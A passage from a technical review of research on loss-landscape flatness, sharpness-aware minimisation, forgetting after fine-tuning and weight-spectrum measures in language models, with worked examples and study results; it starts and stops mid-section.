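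- **Larger models.** On the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To keep the architecture the same, they treated each small model as a large one with duplicated weights.

The later tasks were classification problems, such as identifying a hidden symbol in the grammar behind a sentence, and the researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal features for each one. On the grammar and hidden Markov data, the sentences came from the same distribution as in pre-training, so these results concern how well a model's features suit a new task when the inputs don't shift. They don't show that flatness caused the improvement. The harmful objective, for instance, may have raised the trace and separately damaged the features.

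Liu and colleagues also proved a result about distribution shift for a one-layer transformer that learns to fill in a missing bracket in balanced strings of brackets. The transformer can do this by counting the brackets or by memorising strings using random features. The flattest solution counts the brackets. Given enough examples of a new task on random strings, most of which are unbalanced, this solution almost certainly works there too. Extending the proof to realistic models and text would be much harder.

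### Fifty copies of BERT

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatness predicts performance under a real distribution shift. They used 50 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The models did about equally well on new MNLI pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one part of HANS, where simple rules of thumb give wrong answers. Adaptive worst-case sharpness had a rank correlation with OOD error of at most 0.04, and in some cases the flatter models did slightly worse.

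Researchers fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pre-trained on captioned pictures, on photographs using different training settings. Flatter solutions consistently made more errors under distribution shift, when tested on sketches and other unusual images. The learning rate probably explains this, because a high rate tended to produce flatter solutions but also moved the weights further from the pre-trained ones, whose features worked better on unusual images.

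These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two studies asked different questions:

| | Liu and colleagues | Andriushchenko and colleagues (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between models | Training time, size or objective | Random seed in fine-tuning |
| Loss measured for sharpness | Pre-training loss | Fine-tuning loss |
| Measure | Hessian trace | Adaptive worst-case sharpness |
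| Target | Accuracy on a new task after training a classifier for it | Error on shifted data, with no further training |

The flatness of the pre-training loss may reflect how reusable a model's features are, which matters when training a new classifier on them. All 50 BERT models started from the same pre-trained weights, so their features probably differed much less. Their scores on HANS depended more on whether fine-tuning had taught them to rely on shortcuts. These shortcuts usually work on MNLI, so using them barely changes the MNLI loss, and there is no reason to expect the curvature of that loss to differ between models that use them and models that don't. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

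### Tests on larger language models

Newer studies use real text and larger models, but they too mostly measure something other than distribution shift. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. Keeping it constant raised the pre-training loss by 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger one. After fine-tuning, however, the constant-rate models scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than any trained with a falling rate in all six comparisons.

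For the 1-billion-weight model, lowering the learning rate made the Hessian trace two to three times as high. Across the learning-rate schedules, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71, but this figure covers only a few models, which also differed in loss. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wide regions of low loss and less noisy training finds deeper, sharper ones. Changing the schedule therefore alters flatness, loss and perhaps other properties at once, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of flatness.

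O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, controlled for more of these differences. They measured flatness by the Fisher trace, the average squared size of the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability. At a well-fitted minimum, this equals the Hessian trace. An AI judge scored the models on four real business tasks. Across nine base models, the rank correlation between the Fisher trace and the judge's scores was −0.90, compared with −0.35 for loss. But larger models were also much flatter, and controlling for size weakened the Fisher trace's correlation to about −0.15.

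They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models in 224 runs, changing the learning rate, the batch size, and whether they trained all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Within each group of runs with the same model and method, lower loss went with higher quality, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The Fisher trace had weaker correlations, and in one group sharper models did better. When O'Neill and colleagues compared pairs of runs with nearly equal loss, the flatter model had higher quality 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the group. Flatness may therefore add a little information about ID quality, though far less than loss does.

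Flatness was more closely related to what the models retained. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on four tasks, once with Muon and once with AdamW, and tested the eight checkpoints on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows general instructions. The correlation between the Fisher trace and the IFEval score was −0.71, against −0.36 for loss, and on every task the Muon model was flatter and scored higher on IFEval. IFEval prompts differ from the fine-tuning data, but the base models could already follow instructions, so the result is better evidence about forgetting than about handling new kinds of data. With only two optimisers, it's also possible that Muon lowers the trace and reduces forgetting through separate mechanisms.

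### Sharpness depends on the function learned

A model can also be sharp because its task requires fine distinctions. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained small networks to separate points on an inner ring from points on an outer one. As they moved the rings closer together, the networks became sharper on two measures that correct for layer-wise rescaling, but every network classified all the test points correctly. Randomly changing the training labels made the networks much sharper still and lowered their test accuracy. High sharpness can therefore come from memorising wrong labels or from learning a correct boundary between classes that lie close together.

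Larger image classifiers showed a similar pattern. Common methods for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay and randomly altering the training images, often produced sharper models that were more accurate on clean and corrupted images. The pattern varied with the network and dataset, so sharpness is not a reliable sign of quality either.

This may help explain another of O'Neill and colleagues' results. When they varied the number of passes over the fine-tuning data and controlled for loss, sharper models tended to score higher on the business task (a correlation of 0.34) and slightly lower on IFEval (−0.19). A model specialised in a task may need to make finer distinctions to do it well, and may get worse at other tasks as a result. Choosing the flattest checkpoint could then favour a model that has learned less of the task.

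## Training language models for flatness

Comparing trained models cannot show whether flatness itself improves performance, so researchers also change the training to favour flat solutions, usually with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). In language models, the original form of SAM slightly worsens the loss on new text from the training distribution, but the resulting models lose fewer of their abilities when they are later fine-tuned or compressed. Hardly any studies have tested whether SAM helps under distribution shift.

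### One step of SAM

Ordinary training lowers the loss L at the current weights w. SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ)

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so each training step uses an estimate:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w on a batch of data.
2. Move uphill by the fixed distance ρ, to w′ = w + ρ × g/‖g‖.
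3. Compute a second gradient, g′, at w′ on the same batch.
4. Return to w and update it with the second gradient: new w = w − η × g′, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is 4a² + b², which is steeper along a. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, one step looks like this:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| First gradient | 0.80 | 0.20 |
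| Value after moving uphill | 0.197 | 0.124 |
| Second gradient | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Value after the update | 0.021 | 0.088 |

The second gradient is almost twice the first for a, but only a quarter larger for b. SAM therefore strengthens the update most in the steepest directions. For small ρ, its update is close to that of ordinary training with an added penalty of ρ‖g‖. In a sharp valley the gradient grows quickly with distance from the bottom, so the penalty favours wider valleys.

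Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that computing the second gradient at one point and applying it at another helps because that gradient usually points closer to the worst nearby weights than the first does, so moving the opposite way is better at getting away from them. In the example, the worst direction is nearly along a, and the ratio between the two components rises from 4 in the first gradient to 6.3 in the second. They also found that this estimate of the worst direction is often inaccurate in image classifiers, and that taking several uphill steps can make it less accurate.

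Computing each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass over the batch. SAM computes two gradients per step, and the second cannot start until the first is finished, so each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

### Why plain SAM does worse in pre-training

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), Singh, Mobahi and colleagues pre-trained transformers on C4 web text. In models with up to 118 million weights, SAM used more computation than AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, but reached a slightly higher held-out loss. The smallest radius they tried worked best and larger ones quickly made the loss worse, so the best radius for plain SAM was zero, which is equivalent to not using it.

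Their explanation starts from the two stages by which weights affect the loss. The weights determine the logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and the logits determine the loss. The gradient is a product of one factor for each stage:

gradient = (how the logits change with the weights) × (how the loss changes with the logits)

SAM penalises the size of this product, so training can lower the penalty by changing either factor. Singh and colleagues call changes to the first factor the functional path and changes to the second the logit path.

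A model can become flatter through its logits just by becoming overconfident. If it chooses between two tokens and gives one of them probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The drop is the same whether or not the likely token is correct. Confident mistakes still increase the ordinary loss, but SAM's penalty acts in the opposite direction.

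Singh and colleagues measured how much each path contributed to the penalty's gradient during ordinary AdamW training. In transformers that classify images, the two contributions soon became comparable in size, while in language models the logit path accounted for nearly all of the gradient. The two paths also tended to point in opposite directions, so following the logit path could make the function itself sharper. The number of possible outputs is unlikely to explain the difference between image and language models, because some of the image datasets had very large numbers of classes. These measurements are only indirect evidence that overconfidence raises the loss.

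### Functional-SAM

If the logit path causes the problem, removing it should help. Write J for how the logits change with the weights and e for how the loss changes with the logits. The two methods then compute:

SAM: J(w′) × e(w′)

Functional-SAM: J(w′) × e(w)

Functional-SAM takes the same uphill step but keeps the prediction errors from the original weights, so becoming more confident no longer helps in the same way. It costs as much as SAM. Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which scales the uphill step for each weight in the way AdamW already scales its updates. The two changes worked best together:

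| Weights | Training length | AdamW loss | Plain SAM loss | Functional-SAM loss, with preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 20 tokens per weight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 118 million | 20 tokens per weight | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 10,000 steps | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| 1.2 billion | 20 tokens per weight | 2.63 | Training failed | 2.61 |

In the third row, plain SAM also failed until they introduced its uphill step gradually.

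The gains are small but larger than the noise, since repeated runs of a 2-million-weight model differed only in about the fourth decimal place. However, the comparison gives each method the same number of steps, and Functional-SAM uses about twice as much computation per step. Training the largest model with AdamW on about 24 billion tokens instead of 1.3 billion lowered its loss by 0.45, or roughly 0.1 per doubling. Training for twice as long with AdamW would therefore probably have helped more than Functional-SAM did. Functional-SAM is more promising when developers are short of data, although Singh and colleagues did not test repeated passes over the same text.

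They also measured the sharpness of the finished models. These are the results for the 24-million-weight model:

| Training | Held-out loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| Plain SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| SAM with preconditioning | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM with preconditioning | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

Plain SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue by about three-quarters but still produced the model with the highest loss. The trace did not predict loss consistently either. In this comparison, the model with the lowest trace also had the lowest loss, but at 118 million weights, plain SAM had the lowest trace, at 2,236 against 3,299 for AdamW, and again the highest loss. Training can therefore reduce sharpness without improving generalisation.

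All these losses were measured on held-out C4 text, so they are in-distribution results. A lower loss on C4 may well bring a lower loss on other text, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether Functional-SAM changes how the two losses are related.

### Forgetting depends on distance and curvature

Flatness has a more direct connection with later changes to the weights. Suppose that fine-tuning changes a pre-trained model's weights from w to w + Δ. The loss on the pre-training text then becomes approximately

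L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian of the pre-training loss at w. After long pre-training the gradient is small, which leaves the last term. Write κ for the curvature in the direction of the change, ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖². Then

forgetting = L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

For example, if fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 4, the pre-training loss rises by ½ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. With a curvature of 0.8, it rises by only 0.1. Doubling the distance would quadruple either rise.

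*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to motivate pre-training with plain SAM. Developers don't know during pre-training which direction a later change will take, so the hope is that SAM lowers the curvature in most directions. The formula does not depend on how the curvature became low, so even flatness that doesn't improve held-out loss could protect a model from forgetting.

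Researchers pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million weights, using AdamW or SAM, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. A model can avoid forgetting by barely learning the new task, so they fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared those that had reached the same fine-tuning loss. For a 60-million-weight model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after pre-training with AdamW and 0.1 after pre-training with SAM. SAM's advantage was smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions and answers, probably because it most resembles the pre-training text.

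When Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pre-training loss, the SAM models still forgot less than the AdamW models. SAM's benefit therefore doesn't seem to come only from slower training, which could have the same effect as stopping early. The SAM runs used about twice as much computation, but training AdamW on more tokens would probably not have closed the gap, because the AdamW models became more fragile the longer they trained and SAM's advantage grew.

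The SAM models also lost less performance under quantisation, a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer bits. At 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. At the largest token budgets, the rise with SAM was a third to a half as large as with AdamW. Adding random noise to the weights gave the same pattern.

### The test on a model with a billion weights

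Using SAM throughout pre-training would take a lot of extra compute for a large model. Watts and colleagues found that using it only in the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute. They then took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, and mid-trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either AdamW or SAM.

The SAM version started slightly behind the AdamW version, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks against 43.2. Its average then fell 31% less than AdamW's after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% less after StackMathQA (both mathematics datasets), and 35% less after Tülu-3. Watts and colleagues measured every drop from AdamW's 43.2, which slightly understates SAM's advantage.

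The result for the fourth dataset, MusicPile, is unclear. Watts and colleagues write in their results section that SAM made the model more robust on all four datasets, but they write in their conclusion that it did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. They give no percentage for MusicPile, so the safest reading is that there was no clear gain. This is surprising because MusicPile showed some of the largest gains in the 60-million-weight models.

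Under 4-bit quantisation, SAM reduced the loss of benchmark performance by 40%, but most of this came from the mathematics problems in GSM8K:

| | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks, before quantisation | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| Average of ten benchmarks, after quantisation | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K, before quantisation | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K, after quantisation | 21.6 | 35.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about four-fifths of SAM's advantage after quantisation. Without GSM8K, the drop from AdamW's original average would be only about 17% smaller with SAM than with AdamW. GSM8K problems take several steps to solve, so small errors may accumulate and make the benchmark unusually sensitive to damaged weights. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since the comparison uses only one mid-trained model per optimiser.

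Watts and colleagues tested the curvature explanation on the 60-million-weight models. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. The formula for forgetting usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. It was least accurate for the models pre-trained on the most tokens, which were also the models SAM helped most. Curvature therefore probably explains part of the benefit, but we cannot use the formula to work out how much.

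### Longer pre-training can make models more fragile

The growing fragility of the AdamW models matches an earlier finding about public checkpoints. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it did about 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". They did not find it in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

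Their explanation is that longer pre-training improves the base model but also makes a given change to its weights more damaging. At first the improvement is larger, so the fine-tuned model gets better too. Eventually the extra damage outweighs the improvement, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

They proved that this happens in a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Suppose random noise with standard deviation γ then changes every weight. In a network with layers of width d, learning a further feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

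(2dγ² − σ) × σ

If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, then 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 can lower the loss after noise is added by up to 0.24. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 raises that loss by at least 0.06, because the weights that encode the feature also let the noise cause new errors. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so learning each one improves the network without noise but makes it worse once noise is added.

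The learning rate is a second possible explanation. If the curvature in some direction is c, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηc. When c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the weights leave the valley. At a learning rate of 0.001, the weights can't settle in valleys with a curvature above 2,000. At 0.0001, this limit rises to 20,000. AdamW rescales its steps, so the limit does not apply exactly, but by the same reasoning models may become sharper when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training.

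Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness in public models by adding noise to the weights and checking how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose quickly once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate caused both changes, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

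The number of training tokens may matter too. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of their small-scale experiments, and models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of more tokens is hard to separate from the effect of low learning rates.

In one experiment, Watts and colleagues varied the learning rate using AdamW without SAM, training 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens. The highest peak learning rate they tried preserved abilities best, and it was ten times the rate that gave the lowest pre-training loss. Lowering the rate over only the last 5% of training preserved abilities best, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss. This is consistent with Yano and colleagues' finding that their models did better after fine-tuning when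 the learning rate had stayed constant. Unlike SAM, these changes add no computation, but they can worsen the base model.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each and found that, at equal training loss, models fine-tuned with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities. In their measurements, halving the size of a training step halved the change in the model's internal features but usually kept more than half of the improvement in loss. Many small steps could therefore reach the same loss while changing the features less. Because the study compared models at equal training loss, it doesn't show whether those with lower learning rates did equally well on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

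### Flatness during fine-tuning

Developers can also apply SAM during fine-tuning, where doubling the computation matters less. Most studies of SAM in fine-tuning evaluate the model only on held-out examples from the fine-tuning datasets. For example, *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAM to LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. EFlat-LoRA reuses earlier uphill steps, so it needs only one gradient per training step and takes 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA. It raised the average score on GLUE, a group of language tests, from 88.4 to 89.4, but these are all in-distribution results.

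Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present SL-SAM in *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*. At each step, the method chooses some of the model's layers, favouring those with large gradients, and computes the two gradients used in sharpness-aware minimisation only for those layers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Open-Platypus, a dataset meant to improve reasoning, and tested it on eight sets of questions from other sources.

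| Fine-tuning method | Average of eight tests | RTE | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 59.04 | 70.76 | 57.36 |
| Ordinary SAM with AdamW | 59.29 | 72.56 | 57.39 |
| SL-SAM | 59.36 | 73.29 | 57.37 |

SL-SAM had the highest average, but only 0.32 points above AdamW. Almost all of the gain comes from RTE, where SL-SAM answered seven more of the 277 questions correctly. The methods scored nearly the same on the other seven tests. The base model had already learned to answer questions like these, so even a larger gain might have reflected less forgetting rather than better handling of unfamiliar data.

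Weight averaging is a way to look for flat solutions that takes less compute. Developers average the weights of several checkpoints into a single model. If the loss is 4a² and training bounces between a = 0.1 and a = −0.1, each checkpoint has a loss of 0.04, but their average, a = 0, has a loss of 0. This works only if the checkpoints lie in the same valley, since the average of checkpoints from separate valleys may lie on the ridge between them. Wen, Wu and colleagues found that averaging pre-training checkpoints reduced the swings on their shortcut tests. This is some evidence that averaging helps beyond ordinary test data, but it does not show that flatness was the reason.

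### Changed weights and changed data

Low curvature limits forgetting, at least for small changes to the weights, but a simple example shows that it does not necessarily reduce the drop in performance under distribution shift.

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative from two inputs, the wording and the star rating. Each input is 1 if positive and −1 if negative. In the training data, both inputs always equal the correct answer. The model's output is w₁ × wording + w₂ × stars, and its loss is the squared error, so the training loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

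A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the wording, and a model with weights (0, 1) uses only the stars. Both fit the training data perfectly. Adding Δ₁ to the first weight and Δ₂ to the second gives either model a training loss of (Δ₁ + Δ₂)², so the two models are equally flat in every direction. On a website where the star ratings are random but the wording is still reliable, the model that uses the wording makes no mistakes, while the one that uses the stars is right only half the time. SAM uses only the training loss, so it does not favour either model.

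The two kinds of robustness can still overlap after fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a model on legal questions and a user asks it about cooking, the question is far from the fine-tuning data but close to much of the pre-training data. A model that has forgotten less will probably answer better. Springer et al. and Rofin et al. use "OOD" to mean general tasks like this, which differ from the fine-tuning task. Their results do not cover inputs that differ from both the pre-training and fine-tuning data, or shifts in which a shortcut from the training data stops working. To test whether flatness helps when shortcuts fail, researchers could take one base model trained with SAM and another trained with AdamW, fine-tune both on MNLI to the same ID accuracy, and compare them on HANS, where the usual shortcuts give wrong answers.

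## The spectrum of the weight matrices, as predictor and as training guide

The spectral exponent, α, can be computed from a model's weights alone, unlike sharpness. Its supporters argue that a smaller exponent indicates a better-trained layer. The exponent correlates with quality in some groups of language models, and two training methods that use it have lowered perplexity. It is much less clear that the exponent itself causes these gains, and hardly any of this work tests models under distribution shift.

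### Computing the exponent

The calculation treats each weight matrix W separately:

1. Multiply the transpose of W by W to get the correlation matrix, X = WᵀW.
2. Find the eigenvalues of X. They are the squares of W's singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches its input in different directions.
3. Fit a power law, p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), to the largest eigenvalues, where p(λ) is how densely eigenvalues occur around the value λ. A small α means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.
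4. Average α over the matrices to get one number for the model.

A common way to do the fit is the Hill estimator. Sort the n eigenvalues from smallest to largest and choose how many of the largest, k, to use:

α = 1 + k / [sum of ln(λ / λ_(n−k)) over the k largest eigenvalues λ]

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and k = 3. The reference value λ_(n−k) is 1, and the sum is ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8 = 4.16, so α = 1 + 3/4.16, or about 1.72. A more even spectrum of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 gives an α of 6.56.

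Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, which leaves their ratios, and so the exponent α, unchanged. The objection that sharpness changes when the weights are rescaled therefore does not apply to α.

The value of α depends on the choice of k, though. The same four eigenvalues give an α of 1.96 for k = 2 and 2.44 for k = 1. Real matrices have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, but researchers still have to decide where the tail begins. Some search for the cut-off that gives the best fit, while others always use the largest half of the eigenvalues.

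The eigenvalues may not follow a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) repeats a warning from statistics that no test can reliably tell a power law from a log-normal distribution without an exceptionally large sample. Yang and colleagues add that the fit is usually poor when α is above 4, and they advise against relying on such values. They also fitted exponential distributions and truncated power laws, p(λ) ∝ λ^(−β) × e^(−cλ), which fall off faster than a plain power law at large λ.

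### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

The claim that small exponents are good comes from a comparison with random matrices. If the entries of an N × M matrix are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and X is divided by N, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix lie between

σ² × (1 − √(M/N))² and σ² × (1 + √(M/N))²

With σ = 1 and four times as many rows as columns, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. Eigenvalues well above 2.25 suggest that training has put some structure into the matrix.

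In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) compared the eigenvalues of image classifiers' weight matrices with the pattern expected from random matrices. In one layer of LeNet5, a small network from 1998, most eigenvalues fitted the random pattern, with a few outliers above it. In AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, no random pattern fitted well and the spectrum had a heavy tail. They call this "heavy-tailed self-regularisation" because it appears even without any explicit method against overfitting.

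Martin and Mahoney also trained a small version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batches shrank, the spectra changed from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose, but the smaller batches may have caused each change separately. They conjecture that all large, well-trained networks have heavy tails. A later theory, *SETOL* (2025), includes the link between heavy tails and better generalisation as a key assumption, so it is not independent evidence for that link.

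Papers differ on which values of α are healthy. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4, and describes lower values as a sign of overfitting and higher ones as a sign of too little training. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, give a range of 2 to 6.

### Twenty-eight measures on transformers

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test on language, comparing 28 measures. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, the number of training sentences (160,000 to 2.56 million), and either the width or the depth. They scored each model with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

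Their first analysis followed each model through training and computed Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the BLEU score across epochs (passes over the data). Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2023), in *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap*, the conference version of the study, ordered the measures by how well they did. These are the places of six of them, with 1 the best and 28 the worst:

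| Measure | Place for predicting BLEU | Place for predicting the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate of a fitted exponential | 1 | 28 |
| Decay rate of a truncated power law | 2 | 26 |
| Spectral exponent α | 8 | 21 |
| Flatness measure from a PAC-Bayes bound | 17 | 11 |
| Product of the layers' largest eigenvalues, divided by the squared margin | 26 | 1 |
| Average log of the layers' largest eigenvalues | 28 | 3 |

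The ranking of measures by how well they predict BLEU is almost the reverse of their ranking for the generalisation gap. Measures of the spectrum's shape predicted BLEU best, while norms and most margin and PAC-Bayes measures predicted the gap. One margin measure came fourth for BLEU, but its margins were negative throughout training, so the theory behind it did not apply.

Correlations within a training run are fairly weak evidence, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with a steadily improving score. A more demanding check used models trained without dropout, which began to overfit. The decay rate of the truncated power law still tracked their BLEU scores.

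The second analysis compared finished models that differed in one hyperparameter:

- **Number of training sentences.** Several shape measures had rank correlations close to 1 with BLEU. This is less useful than it sounds, since developers know how much data they used.
- **Learning rate.** Shape measures also did well, except when the comparison included very high rates. The overall trend could then run opposite to the trend within each group, another case of Simpson's paradox.
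- **Width.** Most shape measures ranked the models well, but two did not. One of them, the stable rank, tends to rise with the size of the matrix whatever the model's quality.
- **Depth.** BLEU hardly changed, so the correlations say little.

Badly tuned models could also reverse the relation between the exponent and BLEU. Someone who downloads a model often doesn't know how well its developers tuned it, which weakens the case for a measure that needs no data.

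The third analysis covered 51 pre-trained models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Shape measures again did better than norms, but no measure had a particularly strong rank correlation with quality within the eight model families. Several families had only three models, for which Spearman's correlation without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Yang and colleagues expected larger models in a family to be better, so counting the weights would probably have worked at least as well. In a set of 24 small BERT models, ranking by the decay rate of the truncated power law correctly placed wider models above narrower ones but wrongly placed shallower models above deeper ones.

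The study tested the translation models on the same kind of text they were trained on. It therefore supports shape measures as predictors of in-distribution performance, mainly for similar models trained in similar ways.

### Good models with bad exponents

Like Dinh and colleagues in their argument against sharpness, Mason-Williams and colleagues built networks that behave alike but have very different values of the measure. They could do this because resetting some layers of a trained network to random values has little effect on its output.

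They first trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, and test accuracy averaged 96.8%. Resetting any one of three middle layers to its initial weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but often moved that layer's α far outside the healthy range. Replacing a layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to about chance, yet some of these layers had an α around 5.

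They then randomised individual layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large. Randomising a layer often did little harm, whatever the resulting α, and the rank correlation between α and performance was −0.04 for GPT-2 and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. This is good evidence against using α to judge whether a particular layer is sound. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between whole models, because ordinary training does not produce a network with one random layer.

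Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whole networks by holding the singular values fixed during training, so that α stayed between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. All three groups reached around 90% accuracy, so a network doesn't need a healthy exponent to perform at that level. Fixing the singular values also kept all three groups well below the 96.8% that ordinary networks reached, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the exponent matters for the last few points.

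Common ways of setting the initial weights may partly explain why trained networks tend to have similar exponents. In the digit networks, a higher α before training usually led to a higher α afterwards, and some networks that generalised well ended with an α outside the healthy range.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) gives a counterexample from ordinary language-model training, in which a change of architecture improved the exponents but made the model worse. It compared a standard transformer with one that used a function limiting the size of the signals in place of layer normalisation. In one comparison, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had an α below 6, against 63.6% for the standard model, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

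None of these studies settles how well the exponent ranks current large models. Yang and colleagues tested pre-trained models from the generation of BERT and GPT-2, and the largest language model in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments has about a billion weights.

### AlphaDecay

Researchers have also used the exponent during training, to treat some matrices differently from others. He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, used it to set weight decay, which normally has the same strength throughout the model. Every 500 steps, their method computes α for each matrix from the largest half of its eigenvalues, then sets

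decay for matrix i = base decay × [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (α_i − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)]

Here α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest exponents in the model. With s₁ = 0.67 and s₂ = 5, matrices with exponents of 2, 3 and 4 get 0.67, 2.84 and 5 times the base decay. In practice, the attention matrices that compare tokens have low exponents and get weak decay, while the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, have high exponents and get strong decay.

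The aim is to make the exponents more equal. AlphaDecay lowered the high exponents and raised the low ones, and raising the low ones would make little sense if smaller exponents were always better.

He et al. pre-trained models on C4 and measured perplexity on held-out C4 text. In a model with a billion weights, perplexity was 14.66 with uniform decay and 14.55 with AlphaDecay when each method used its best base decay. The improvement was larger when the base decay was too weak, from 15.03 to 14.63. AlphaDecay gives most matrices more than the base decay, so some of this larger gain may come from stronger decay overall. Stronger decay cannot explain all of AlphaDecay's benefit, because in a sweep of eight base values on a 135-million-weight model, the best perplexity was 23.08 with uniform decay and 22.73 with AlphaDecay.

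### Layerwise learning rates

He, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, applied the same idea to the learning rate:

rate for matrix i = base rate × [1 + (s − 1) × (α_i − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)]

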